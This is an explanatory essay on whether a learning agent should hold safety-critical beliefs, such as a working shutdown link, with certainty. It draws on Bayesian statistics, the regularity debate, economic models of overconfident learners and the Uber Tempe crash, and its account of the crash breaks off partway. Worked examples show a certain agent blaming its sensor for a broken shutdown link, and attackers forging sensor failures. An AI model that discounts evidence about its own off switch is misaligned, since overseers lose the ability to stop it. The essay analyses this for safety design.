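# Should an AI Be Certain of Safety-Critical Propositions When Its Model May Be Wrong?

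## What a probability of zero or one does to a learning agent

An artificial agent that learns from experience must be able to revise its beliefs. The Bayesian agent, one widely studied design, assigns a probability between 0 and 1 to each hypothesis about its surroundings and updates those probabilities by a fixed formula whenever it observes something. Some of its beliefs concern safety-critical propositions, which are claims about the world or the agent whose truth determines whether an action is dangerous. Examples include "the off switch works", "nobody is standing behind the vehicle" and "my message will never be read".

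A designer who fears that an agent will reason its way to the wrong view of a safety-critical claim, or be tricked into it, may fix the claim's probability at exactly 0 or 1. Bayes' rule cannot alter either value, so no argument, forgery or run of odd data will change the agent's view, but neither will good evidence that the designer was wrong. Whether this trade-off is sensible depends heavily on the details.

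From here on, certainty means a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A probability of 0.999999 is only strong confidence, and it behaves very differently.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 0.9 becomes 9:1 and 0.5 becomes 1:1. The agent's probabilities before it takes a piece of evidence into account are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

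posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* gives an example in which somebody rolls a six-sided die out of sight, and a bell rings with probability 0.2 if the die shows a 1 and 0.1 otherwise. The prior odds on a 1 are 1:5. The bell rings, and since the likelihood ratio is 2, the posterior odds are 2:5, or a probability of about 0.29.

Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a million, and each observation is ten times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds start at 1:999,999. After six observations they are almost exactly even, and after nine they are about 1000:1, so the agent now gives the hypothesis a probability of about 99.9%.

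With a prior of exactly 0, the odds start at 0:1. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that multiplying 0:1 by any finite likelihood ratio gives 0:1 again. The probability therefore stays at 0 however many observations the agent makes. A prior of 1 has the same effect, because the negation of the hypothesis then has a prior of 0.

The difference between a tiny probability and zero is easier to see on a logarithmic scale. If a factor of ten in the odds counts as 10 decibels, a prior of one in a million is at about −60. Each of the observations above adds 10, so six of them bring the total to about 0, which is even odds. Going from 0.9999 to 0.99999 also takes about 10 decibels, although the two numbers look almost identical. Zero is at minus infinity and one is at plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can move an agent to or from either. *0 And 1 Are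 Not Probabilities* draws the radical conclusion that 0 and 1 are not probabilities at all, much as infinity is not a real number. Adopting this view would require considerable changes to probability theory, because many theorems assume that the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to 1.

A positive prior does not guarantee that an agent will learn within a useful time. Pruss (2021) notes that if beings like us had a prior of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for relativity theory, we would have no hope of confirming it before the universe runs down.

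### Cromwell's rule

Statisticians call the advice to avoid probabilities of zero and one Cromwell's rule. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, observed that the usual Bayesian axioms allow a prior of zero, and thought this a defect. It seemed to him "unreasonably rigid to fly in the face of all evidence". He proposed an extra axiom that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them gets probability zero. He named it after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650 and begged its members to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

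The best-known illustration comes from Lindley's textbook *Making Decisions*. In a passage that Statistics How To reproduces, he tells the reader to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", even if it is only one in a million. A reader who assigned a probability of zero would have to remain unmoved even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

The 1980 paper has a less famous example that is closer to the problem designers face. A scientist models a string of zeros and ones as tosses of a fair coin, fixing the chance of a one at exactly ½. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist's probability that the next digit is a one is still ½. This is because the model gives probability zero to every other bias of the coin, even though it gives each possible string of a hundred digits a positive probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

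Lindley then lets the coin's bias be unknown, with some probability density everywhere between 0 and 1, so the scientist can learn from the run of zeros. But if the digits strictly alternate, 0101, the scientist keeps giving each digit a probability of about ½, because the model treats the digits as independent. A model in which each digit depends on the one before it can handle the alternation but fails on a repeating pattern of three. Each model gives no weight to the possibilities that the next one adds. Nobody can write down the last model in the series, so Lindley's compromise is to work with a simple model, give it a probability near one, and be ready to abandon it when the data fit it badly. For an agent that runs without supervision, the difficulty is that somebody has to program this readiness.

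The agent cannot rely on its own opinion of its reliability instead. A. P. Dawid proved that every Bayesian expects, with probability one, to be well calibrated in the long run, meaning that events given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time. Lindley points out that this "probability one" is the Bayesian's own. The agent that believed the coin was fair and then saw a hundred zeros had been sure beforehand that it would be well calibrated, and would also have said that a hundred zeros were almost impossible.

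### Objections to the rule

Logic is the usual exception to Cromwell's rule. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, from a group of Cambridge statisticians, allows a probability of 1 for whatever logic can show to be true and 0 for whatever it can show to be false. Lindley allows the same exception, but only after somebody has done the logic. For most people, the probability that the millionth digit of π is a 7 is 0.1, and they can change it to 0 or 1 without breaking the rule once the digit has been calculated. Engineers may think this exception covers more than it does. A proof that a control program never issues a certain command establishes a logical truth about the program, but whether the hardware runs the program as written and whether somebody connected the right wire are facts about the world, so Cromwell's rule still applies to them.

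The rule cannot hold for every exact value of a continuous quantity. If a voltage can take any value between 0 and 5, there are too many values for each to have a positive probability, and any smooth distribution gives every one of them zero. Lindley therefore requires only that the probability density be positive over the whole range, so that every interval, however short, has a positive probability. This is enough in practice because instruments measure values only to within an interval.

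Philosophers have taken this debate further under the name of regularity, the principle that a rational agent gives probability zero only to what it regards as impossible. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both defended it in 1980. Lewis complained that anyone who violated it "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Skyrms argued from betting. If an agent gives probability zero to something that could happen, it should consider it fair to give away a ticket that obliges it to pay the holder a dollar if the thing happens. The agent can lose money on that deal but cannot make any.

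Hájek's *Staying Regular?* gives the standard counterexample, in which a dart lands at random on the real numbers from 0 to 1. The dart could land exactly on ½, but the probability of that must be smaller than the length of every interval around ½, and no positive real number is that small. An endless run of heads from a fair coin raises the same problem, since its probability must be below 1/2ⁿ for every n. Lewis and Skyrms answered with infinitesimals, numbers from an enlarged number system that are above zero and below every positive real number.

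That answer is disputed. Timothy Williamson argued that it fails for the coin. An endless run of heads needs a head on the first toss and then an endless run of heads from the second toss onwards. The second condition looks exactly like the original event, so if the original has probability p, then p equals half of p, and p must be zero even if infinitesimals are allowed. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that the argument is mistaken because it assumes that shifting the sequence along by one toss leaves its probability unchanged, and this assumption fails in the enlarged number system. Hájek also relies on a theorem, which he credits to Pruss, that regularity fails for any set of numbers used as probabilities if the set of possibilities is big enough. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows that four claims about rational confidence cannot all be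 true. Various authors have defended three of them, and the fourth seems at least plausible.

Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, answers Lewis's charge of stubbornness by considering two cases. If an agent can observe events to which it gave probability zero, such as the dart's exact landing point, then a suitable theory of conditional probability lets those observations raise other probabilities from zero, so the agent is not stuck. If no agent can observe anything so precise, then no observation could support the proposition, and refusing to believe it is hardly stubborn.

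I find it hard to see how a designer could borrow this defence for an off switch.

A broken switch is one of only a few possibilities, so an agent can give it a positive probability and revise that probability through ordinary tests. The dart and the endless coin show that a rational agent may sometimes assign probability zero, but they give no reason to assign it to a mechanical fault.

Hájek uses the dart to show that probabilities of zero also affect choices. One option pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on ½ and otherwise nothing, while the other pays nothing whatever happens. The first is plainly better. But expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and for both options that sum is zero. If the million dollars were replaced with a catastrophe, the same calculation would give the catastrophe no weight, however large it was.

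### Support, misspecification and divergence

Hájek and Easwaran both state regularity in terms of what the agent itself treats as possible, which leaves a gap that matters more for machines than for philosophers. A program whose hypotheses don't include a broken switch still satisfies the principle, but it can't learn that the switch is broken any more than a program that assigns that hypothesis a probability of zero.

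The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses to which it assigns more than zero probability. A model is misspecified when the true hypothesis lies outside the support, whether because somebody set its probability to zero on purpose or because nobody thought of it. Lindley's believer in the fair coin has a misspecified model if the coin is biased.

How much the error costs depends on how well the remaining hypotheses can imitate the truth. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If P is the distribution that really produces the data and Q is the one in the model, then

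D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they part. For a source that only ever emits zeros and a model of a fair coin it is log₂(1/0.5), or one bit per observation: each new digit halves the probability that the model gives to the whole record, while the true hypothesis loses nothing. The divergence is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that the source does sometimes produce.

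### Evidence that had probability zero

An infinite divergence means that sooner or later the agent will observe something it had ruled out. It then can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs. The posterior probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the probability of H and E together divided by the probability of E. If E had probability zero, so did H and E together, and the posterior is 0/0, which is undefined.

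One proposal, which goes back to Karl Popper, treats conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. The equation P(H given E) × P(E) = P(H and E) still holds, but when P(E) is zero it holds for any value of P(H given E), so the agent can have a sensible one. Easwaran notes that such an agent can come to believe a proposition to which it had assigned probability zero, provided that what it learns also had probability zero. An agent sure of both its switch and its sensor could thus have, in advance, a probability of 0.9 that the switch is broken if the sensor ever reports a failure, though someone has to supply that number.

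In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, Ortoleva (2010) describes an agent that can replace its prior. The agent assigns weights to several candidate priors, which Ortoleva calls a prior over priors, and uses the one with the most weight. If that prior gave a piece of news a probability above a set threshold, the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, it returns to the full set, multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave the news, and adopts the candidate with the highest product. His example is an investor who has relied on one economic model and meets a financial crisis that the model made very unlikely. The method can handle events to which the working prior gave probability zero, but only because Ortoleva requires every possible piece of news to have positive probability under at least one candidate.

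### Evidence that was only improbable

Real sensors make mistakes, and a sensible model allows for them. Contrary evidence then has a small positive probability, so the agent can update by Bayes' rule without dividing by zero. It keeps its fixed belief by attributing the evidence to something else, such as a sensor error, which is known as explaining away.

This need not be a fault in reasoning. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives the examples of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Astronomers found the planet, Neptune, a year later. Le Verrier reasoned the same way about Mercury and predicted a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's theory eventually accounted for Mercury's orbit.

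Gershman takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens a formula for how the blame divides. Let h be the central hypothesis and a the auxiliary one that connects it with the data, and suppose that the data do nothing except show that h and a are not both true. Then

P(h given the data) = P(h) × [1 − P(a given h)] / [1 − P(a given h) × P(h)]

With both probabilities at 0.9, confidence in h falls to 0.47. If the auxiliary starts at 0.5 instead, confidence in h falls only to 0.82, because the auxiliary is more likely to be the false one. If P(h) is exactly 1, it stays at 1 whatever the auxiliary's probability, unless that is also 1, in which case the fraction is 0/0 again.

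For example, suppose an agent regularly tests its shutdown link by sending a signal down the wire that would carry a stop command, and a sensor reports whether the signal arrived. The agent considers three hypotheses. A test fails with probability 0.001 if the link and sensor both work, 0.5 if the sensor is faulty, and 0.99 if the link is broken.

One agent's designer is sure that the link cannot break and sets the priors at 0.99 for everything working, 0.01 for a faulty sensor and 0 for a broken link. When a test fails, multiplying each prior by the probability of a failure under that hypothesis gives 0.00099, 0.005 and 0. Dividing these by their total, 0.00599, gives probabilities of 0.17 for everything working, 0.83 for a faulty sensor and 0 for a broken link. Another agent's designer moves one percentage point from everything working to the broken link, so the priors are 0.98, 0.01 and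 0.01. After the same failure, the products are 0.00098, 0.005 and 0.0099, and the probability of a broken link is 0.62.

| | All good | Sensor faulty | Link broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain agent, prior | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| after one failed test | 0.165 | 0.835 | 0 |
| after two | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 0 |
| Doubting agent, prior | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| after one failed test | 0.062 | 0.315 | 0.623 |
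| after two | 0.0001 | 0.203 | 0.797 |

Suppose that the link really is broken. After two failures, the doubting agent assigns this a probability of 0.80, while the certain agent assigns more than 0.999 to the false belief that the sensor is to blame. Each further failure makes the certain agent surer of this. It doesn't look stuck from the outside, because its probabilities move a long way in response to evidence and it reaches a firm, reasonable-sounding diagnosis. It may well act on that diagnosis by ignoring the sensor or asking for a new one.

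In the long run, the posterior of a misspecified learner tends to concentrate on the hypothesis in its support with the lowest KL divergence from the truth. When the link really is broken, that divergence is about 9.8 bits per test for "all good" and about 0.9 for "sensor faulty", so the learner tends to settle on "sensor faulty" even though it describes the situation poorly.

Poor fit with the evidence does not lower the agent's confidence either. A faulty sensor would produce twenty failures in a row only about once in a million times, yet after twenty failures the certain agent believes more firmly than ever that the sensor is faulty. This happens because Bayes' rule compares hypotheses with one another and does not test whether any single one is adequate. Lindley accepted this as a feature of the method. He thought that a surprising record should count against a model only when there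 is a reasonable alternative, which the certain agent lacks by design.

A prior of one in a million on the broken link would have been enough, since that hypothesis overtakes the faulty sensor at the fourteenth failure in a row. Ortoleva's rule would also have worked if the agent had a second prior that allowed for a broken link, which in effect keeps the doubt in the weights over priors. If the agent puts a weight of 0.6 on the certain prior and 0.4 on the doubting one, with a threshold of 0.01, it reconsiders after the first failure, because the certain prior gave that failure a probability of only 0.006. The weights become proportional to 0.6 × 0.00599 and 0.4 × 0.01588, so the agent switches to the doubting prior and assigns a probability of 0.62 to a broken link after one test.

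Doubt can also mislead an agent. When the link is sound, about one test in a thousand fails by chance, and the doubting agent then leans towards believing the link is broken. One passed test brings that probability back down to about 0.03, so a chance failure does little harm. Forged failures are a bigger problem, because anybody who can feed the sensor two of them can raise the doubting agent's probability that a working link is broken to 0.80. The certain agent can't be misled this way, which is why certainty appeals to a designer who expects attacks and trusts the wiring.

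### Where a designer can put certainty

When the prior gives a proposition a probability of zero or one, the agent has to adjust its other beliefs to fit. In the shutdown link example, the certain agent ends up wrong about its sensor as well as its link, so anyone who uses its probabilities to find out what needs repair will be misled.

A designer can get much the same behaviour through the reward, the number that the agent tries to maximise. To choose an action, the agent multiplies the reward the action would bring under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis, and adds up the results. If the reward is the same for every action whenever the link is broken, that hypothesis adds the same amount to every total and doesn't affect the choice. The agent ranks its actions exactly as it would if it gave the broken link probability zero and scaled up the probabilities of the other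 two hypotheses to sum to one. This is effective disbelief, which means behaving as if an event were impossible because the reward doesn't depend on the action when the event happens. The agent still updates its beliefs on the evidence. After two failures it puts 0.80 on a broken link, where an engineer could read it, though the agent has no incentive to do anything about it.

The designer can also leave both belief and reward alone and write a rule of action into the program, such as stopping the motors whenever a test fails. Because the rule does not depend on what the agent believes, it works equally well whether the agent is certain or not, and the agent cannot reason its way around the rule as long as it cannot rewrite it. The rule also halts a healthy machine about once in every thousand tests. Its main weakness is that it relies on the sensor. If the sensor sticks on "pass", the rule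 never fires, even if the agent has other grounds for thinking that the link is dead.

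## A learner who is certain of its own ability

The agent that was certain of its shutdown link ended up wrong about its sensor, but its conclusions could not affect the next test. Most agents act on what they have learned, and their actions determine what they observe next. A false certainty can then spoil the data they collect as well as their interpretation of it.

Economists have studied this problem closely, mainly in people who overestimate their own ability. Their work builds on an older theorem about a learner that observes without acting.

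### Berk's theorem

Suppose that observations X₁, X₂, … come independently from a true distribution f\*, and that an agent has a finite list of hypotheses θ, each of which predicts some distribution f_θ. The truth need not be on the list. Let B be the set of hypotheses in the support of the prior that have the smallest KL divergence from the truth:

B = argmin D(f\* ‖ f_θ), over all θ in the support

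In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that, with probability one,

P(B given X₁, …, Xₜ) → 1 as t → ∞

The agent eventually puts all its probability on whichever of its hypotheses are closest to the truth, which is why the agent with the broken link settled on a faulty sensor. If the truth is in the support, its divergence is zero, and the agent settles on it or on a hypothesis that makes identical predictions.

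Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a derivation for two hypotheses, F and G. By Bayes' rule, each observation x adds log[f_F(x)/f_G(x)] to the log odds of F against G. Over many observations, the average of these terms approaches its expected value, D(f\* ‖ f_G) − D(f\* ‖ f_F), so after t observations the log odds have moved by about t times this difference. They grow without limit even if the difference is tiny and both hypotheses fit badly.

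In one of Liang's examples, a signal is either high or low. The first hypothesis predicts a high signal 80 per cent of the time and the second predicts 50 per cent, while the true figure is two in three. Their divergences from the truth are 0.070 and 0.082 bits per observation, so the agent eventually favours the first. Because the difference is small, chance can make the second look more probable for thousands of observations. By the hundred-thousandth, the agent almost certainly finds the first far more probable. It is then practically sure that high signals turn up 80 per cent of the time, even though they make up about 67 per cent of its own record.

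### When the learner also acts

Berk's theorem assumes that the learner's actions don't affect the data. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's output in each period depends on their action, their ability, an unknown feature of the circumstances and random noise. The person overestimates their ability and is certain of the estimate. Otherwise the person is an ideal learner, who starts with a correct prior about the circumstances and applies Bayes' rule without error.

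Heidhues and colleagues' leading example is a team member who overestimates his own ability. The team's results disappoint him, and since he is sure of his ability, he concludes that his colleagues are less talented or lazier than he thought. He takes more control of the work, which makes the team perform worse, and he treats the worse results as further evidence against his colleagues. They point to a pattern that management researchers had already called "set-up-to-fail syndrome", in which a manager responds to a subordinate's poor results with tighter control and duller tasks, the subordinate loses motivation, and the results get worse.

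Certainty is a strong assumption to make about a person. Heidhues and colleagues defend it partly because it keeps the mathematics simple and partly because many psychologists think people are extremely reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. They also show that somebody who starts out unsure of their ability, but regularly overestimates their share of the output, can arrive at exactly the same false beliefs.

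### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest in a model that Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, use for a firm's advertising. With ability in place of the firm's baseline sales, it reads

output = ability + quality × effort − effort²/2 + noise

"Quality" is how much each unit of effort on the project adds to output, and the last term before the noise is the amount that effort subtracts from output. The best effort equals the quality. If the true quality is 4, the best effort is also 4, and output is on average 8 more than the agent's ability.

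The agent knows this formula. It is certain that its ability is 3 higher than it really is, and it always sets its effort equal to its current estimate of quality. Suppose it happens to start with the correct estimate, 4. It expects an average output of 11 above its true ability and gets 8. A shortfall of 3 that persists for long enough cannot be noise, and the agent will not blame its ability, so it must have overestimated the quality. At an effort of e, the estimate that accounts for the results satisfies 3 + estimate × e = 4 × e, or

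estimate = 4 − 3/e

With e at 4, this gives an estimate of 3.25. The agent cuts its effort to 3.25 and observes the results for another long period. It must explain the same shortfall of 3 with less effort, so its estimate drops again, to 4 − 3/3.25, or about 3.08. The next values are 3.025 and 3.008, and the process settles at 3, where the results match the agent's expectations. Leaving out its true ability and the cost of effort, it expects 3 + 3 × 3 = 12 and gets 4 × 3 = 12.

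If the agent overrates its ability by d, and d is at most 4, the estimate settles at 2 + √(4 − d). The table compares this with an agent forced to keep its effort at 4.

| Ability overrated by | Estimate of quality, effort held at 4 | Estimate of quality, effort chosen freely | Average output lost by choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.75 | none (effort falls to 0) | 8 |
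| −5 (underrated) | 5.25 | 5 | 0.5 |

An agent that overrates itself by 5 has successive estimates of 2.75, 2.18, 1.71, 1.07 and −0.66. At the last of these, effort seems to do harm, so the agent stops making any. Overrating by 4 is the borderline case. The estimate falls slowly towards 2, but if bad luck takes it any lower, a slide to zero begins. Even the agent that overrates itself by 3 has a tipping point, at an estimate of 1.

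Real learners adjust after every result, rather than after a long spell, and keep their old data, so the decline is smoother. Heidhues and colleagues prove that beliefs converge with probability one in a broad class of such models, and that in some of these models they also do so when the agent is far-sighted and values information.

### What the freedom to act does

If the agent that overrates itself by 3 could not respond to what it learned, it would have a better estimate of quality and would lose nothing. Heidhues and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where the best action rises with the quality of the circumstances but not with ability, and where the agent starts at or near the best action. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* found laboratory support for their theory. Letting biased subjects experiment and gather new information did not help them, and in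 some cases it made matters worse.

Higher stakes also make the agent misjudge its circumstances more. Suppose that output is ability plus circumstances, minus k for each unit of mismatch between the action and the circumstances, and that the agent overrates its ability by 1. If k is 0.5, it eventually underestimates the circumstances by 2. If k is 0.9, it underestimates them by 10. With a steeper penalty, acting on the mistaken belief reduces output more, and the agent then needs an even gloomier view of its circumstances to explain the results.

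Underrating is much less harmful than overrating. An agent that underrates its ability by 5 gets better results than it expected, attributes them to the project and works harder. The unexplained surplus is then spread over more effort, so the agent's next estimate of the project is lower. The estimates run 5.25, 4.95, 5.01 and settle at 5, with a loss of 0.5, compared with 8 for an agent that overrates itself by the same amount. This asymmetry matters to designers because the beliefs they are tempted to treat as certain are usually reassuring ones, such as the belief that a component works.

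Overconfident agents may also give up on good tasks. The agent that overrates itself by 3 at first expects results that average 11 above its true ability, and eventually expects 7.5, which is correct. If another job would yield 7.8 on the same scale, the agent leaves. A realistic agent would have stayed and averaged 8.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The resting points in this example belong to a wider family. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for agents whose models may be misspecified. For a single agent, let σ(x) be the share of the time that it takes action x. Let Q(x) be the true distribution of results from x and Q_θ(x) the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts. The average misfit of θ is

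K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) D(Q(x) ‖ Q_θ(x))

where the sum runs over the actions. The pair of σ and a belief is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- Every action that the agent takes is the best one, given its belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses that make K(σ, θ) as small as possible.

The second condition is Berk's theorem, except that the agent's own actions determine how much weight each kind of evidence receives. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind. However, behaviour may not converge, and an agent that always chooses exactly the best action cannot reach some equilibria.

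In one of their examples, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent, but the instructor is certain that the second equals the first plus the effect of the remark, plus noise. A better performance usually follows a weak one, because the second is likely to be nearer the average, and the instructor credits the criticism. For the same reason, a worse performance usually follows a good one, and the instructor blames the praise. The instructor soon sees reason to criticise even some above-average performances. The instructor wrongly rules out regression to the mean, and so mistakes it for an effect of the remarks.

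Such an agent can pass a demanding test of its own model. Heidhues and colleagues describe an overconfident person who looks back over infinitely many results, subtracts what the model predicted and compares what remains with the noise the model assumed. The two match exactly. An engineer who checked a system by comparing its forecasts with its results would also find nothing wrong.

A small change in effort would still give the agent evidence of its mistake. In the worked example, the agent that overrates itself by 3 has settled on an effort of 3. If it worked at 4 for a while, it would produce 1 unit more than it expected, and at 2 it would produce 1 unit less. It never finds this out because it sees no reason to try either.

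### Replacing the model

The agents so far have only one model each. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021) studies an agent that keeps a rival model in reserve. In every period, the agent calculates the probability of all the results so far under each model. It switches if the rival's figure is more than a set multiple of the current model's, and it may switch back later. Under Ortoleva's rule, by contrast, an agent reconsiders after news that was very improbable under its prior. The overconfident agent gets no such news once it has settled down.

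Ba shows that a model can survive every possible rival, including the true one, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a learner with no other model might settle into. Survival here means that the agent has some chance of keeping the model for good. A self-confirming equilibrium is a Berk–Nash equilibrium in which the model perfectly predicts the results of the agent's chosen actions.

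Ba's proof assumes finite lists of actions and hypotheses, so suppose that effort and quality in the worked example must be whole numbers. The agent that overrates itself by 3 has a self-confirming equilibrium with both at 3, so its false model can persist even against the correct one. The agent that overrates itself by 5 has no such equilibrium. With its effort at zero, it expects 5 more than it gets in every period, and quality cannot explain the gap because it makes no difference without effort. A suitable rival is certain to displace this model, so the larger error is easier to remove even though it does more harm.

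Ba shows that a false model can persist against every rival only if the agent's prior is already concentrated near the equilibrium. An agent that starts out unsure about quality makes bad predictions for a while before it reaches the equilibrium, and a well-chosen rival can replace its model during that time. This suggests that a designer who wants an agent to be able to drop a false belief should supply the alternative early, before the agent's other estimates have adapted to the error.

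Ba also applies the theory to overconfidence and finds that it is more likely to survive than underconfidence because of the same feedback that makes it more harmful. An overconfident learner's pessimism about the circumstances reinforces itself, while an underconfident learner's optimism undermines itself.

### Doubt without experiments

Certainty is not the whole problem, because an agent that can doubt its own ability may still fail to learn the truth. Kaji and colleagues show this for an agent that has a correct model and is uncertain about both ability and quality. Its prior gives positive density to every combination of the two, but under mild conditions on how it chooses its actions, it has no chance of learning both values completely.

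This happens because the agent stops producing informative data. To tell ability and quality apart, it has to see results at different levels of effort. The precision of its quality estimate grows in each period by roughly the square of the gap between its current effort and its average past effort. When the gap is small, the result provides little information about quality, so the estimate hardly moves and the next effort is almost the same as the last. In each period chance multiplies the gap by a factor that averages one, but the gap still tends to shrink, just as a gain of 10 per cent followed by a loss of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original amount. Kaji and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks fast enough for the total information to stay finite.

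A simulation of 2,000 advertisers illustrates this. All of them had the same correct model and the same prior, centred on the true values, and differed only in their luck. After 5,000 periods their estimates had practically stopped moving. By then, 56 per cent overrated their baseline sales, which represent ability here, and 44 per cent underrated them.

A second result is that if an agent's initial belief is firm enough and close enough to a false equilibrium, the agent stays near that equilibrium with a probability as close to one as we like. In the worked example, such an agent might start out almost certain that its ability is 3 higher than it is and that the quality is 3. Strong confidence can therefore have much the same effect as certainty, although the agent could in principle change its mind.

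These results cover automated systems as well as people. Kaji and colleagues mention AI agents that handle recurring decisions, such as bidding or pricing, and are instructed to maximise each period's payoff. Such an agent has no reason to experiment. Their *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) considers an agent that values what it will learn from its actions. Even this agent eventually stops experimenting if it gives future payoffs any less weight than present ones, because the value of further experiments becomes too small.

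The conclusion depends on the agent having no other source of information, and Kaji and colleagues note that outside data or compulsory experiments could change it. Suppose somebody makes the agents in the worked example alternate between efforts of 2 and 4. Before the cost of effort, the results average 8 and 16 above true ability. An agent that is unsure of both its ability and the quality can work out that two more units of effort produced eight more units of output, so the quality is 4, and can then calculate its ability. An agent that is certain that its ability is 3 higher than it is can only find the quality that best fits both results. It settles on 3.1 and goes on expecting 1.2 too much at the lower effort and 0.6 too little at the higher one. The experiment can't correct this agent's belief about its ability, though it can alert somebody else to the error.

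### When a false certainty does no harm

A false belief does no harm if no choice depends on it or on the estimates it distorts. The agent with its effort held at 4 misjudges the project's quality but predicts its output correctly. It would even decide correctly whether to leave for a job with known pay.

An agent can also choose freely and lose nothing if its errors cancel. Suppose that output depends on a person's effort and on the total ability of a team of two. The person has an ability of 5 but is certain that it is 7, and the colleague has an ability of 6. From the team's results, the person infers that the colleague's ability is 4. The total is 11 either way, so the person puts in the right amount of effort. Heidhues and colleagues prove that a person with the wrong belief about ability always ends up acting optimally if, and in a certain sense only if, output depends on ability and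 circumstances through one combined quantity, such as the total here. The person is protected because the data cannot separate the two abilities, which statisticians would normally regard as a drawback. This protection lasts only while the choice depends on the total. If the person has to decide whether to replace the colleague, the mistaken estimate of 4 matters.

If the agent has no adjustable estimate that can absorb the error, the error shows up in its forecasts. Suppose the agent in the worked example is certain of the true quality, 4, and also certain that its ability is 3 higher than it really is. It works at the best level and loses nothing, but its results fall short of its forecasts by an average of 3 for as long as it runs, so anyone who compares the two will notice. Heidhues and colleagues point out that an agent unsure about the distribution of the noise may revise its view of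 the noise instead of its view of its ability, which can hide the problem again.

An error can be visible and still do harm. The agent that overrates itself by 5 also falls short of its forecasts in every period, and it has stopped working altogether. Since it cannot revise its belief about its own ability, the gap between forecast and result is useful only if someone notices it and can change the belief from outside.

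## Two machines built on the assumption that something could not happen

The overconfident learners described so far exist only on paper, but engineers can build a similar certainty into a real machine without writing down a probability. Official investigators have closely examined two examples, a test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and the stall warning of an airliner that crashed in 2009. Neither machine was a Bayesian agent. The car's software used rules to predict how other road users would move, and the stall warning compared a measurement with a threshold. But each design relied on an assumption that the machine could not revise, so the two accidents show what can happen when a machine in effect gives a possibility zero probability.

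### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo was driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A 49-year-old woman was walking a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

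The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the car's software worked. The software classified every object the sensors detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of following that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

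Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. This happened repeatedly in the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
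| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds |

A single position gives no velocity, so after changing the woman's class, the software usually went back to predicting that she would stay still. The sensors tracked her for 4.4 seconds before the software recognised the danger. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about 6 metres in that time, which was enough to show that she was crossing the road. But the software never had more than about 1.1 seconds of this record to use, because it kept starting again when it changed her class.

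At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a stationary object partly blocking the lane and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer steer around her, and it detected an emergency.

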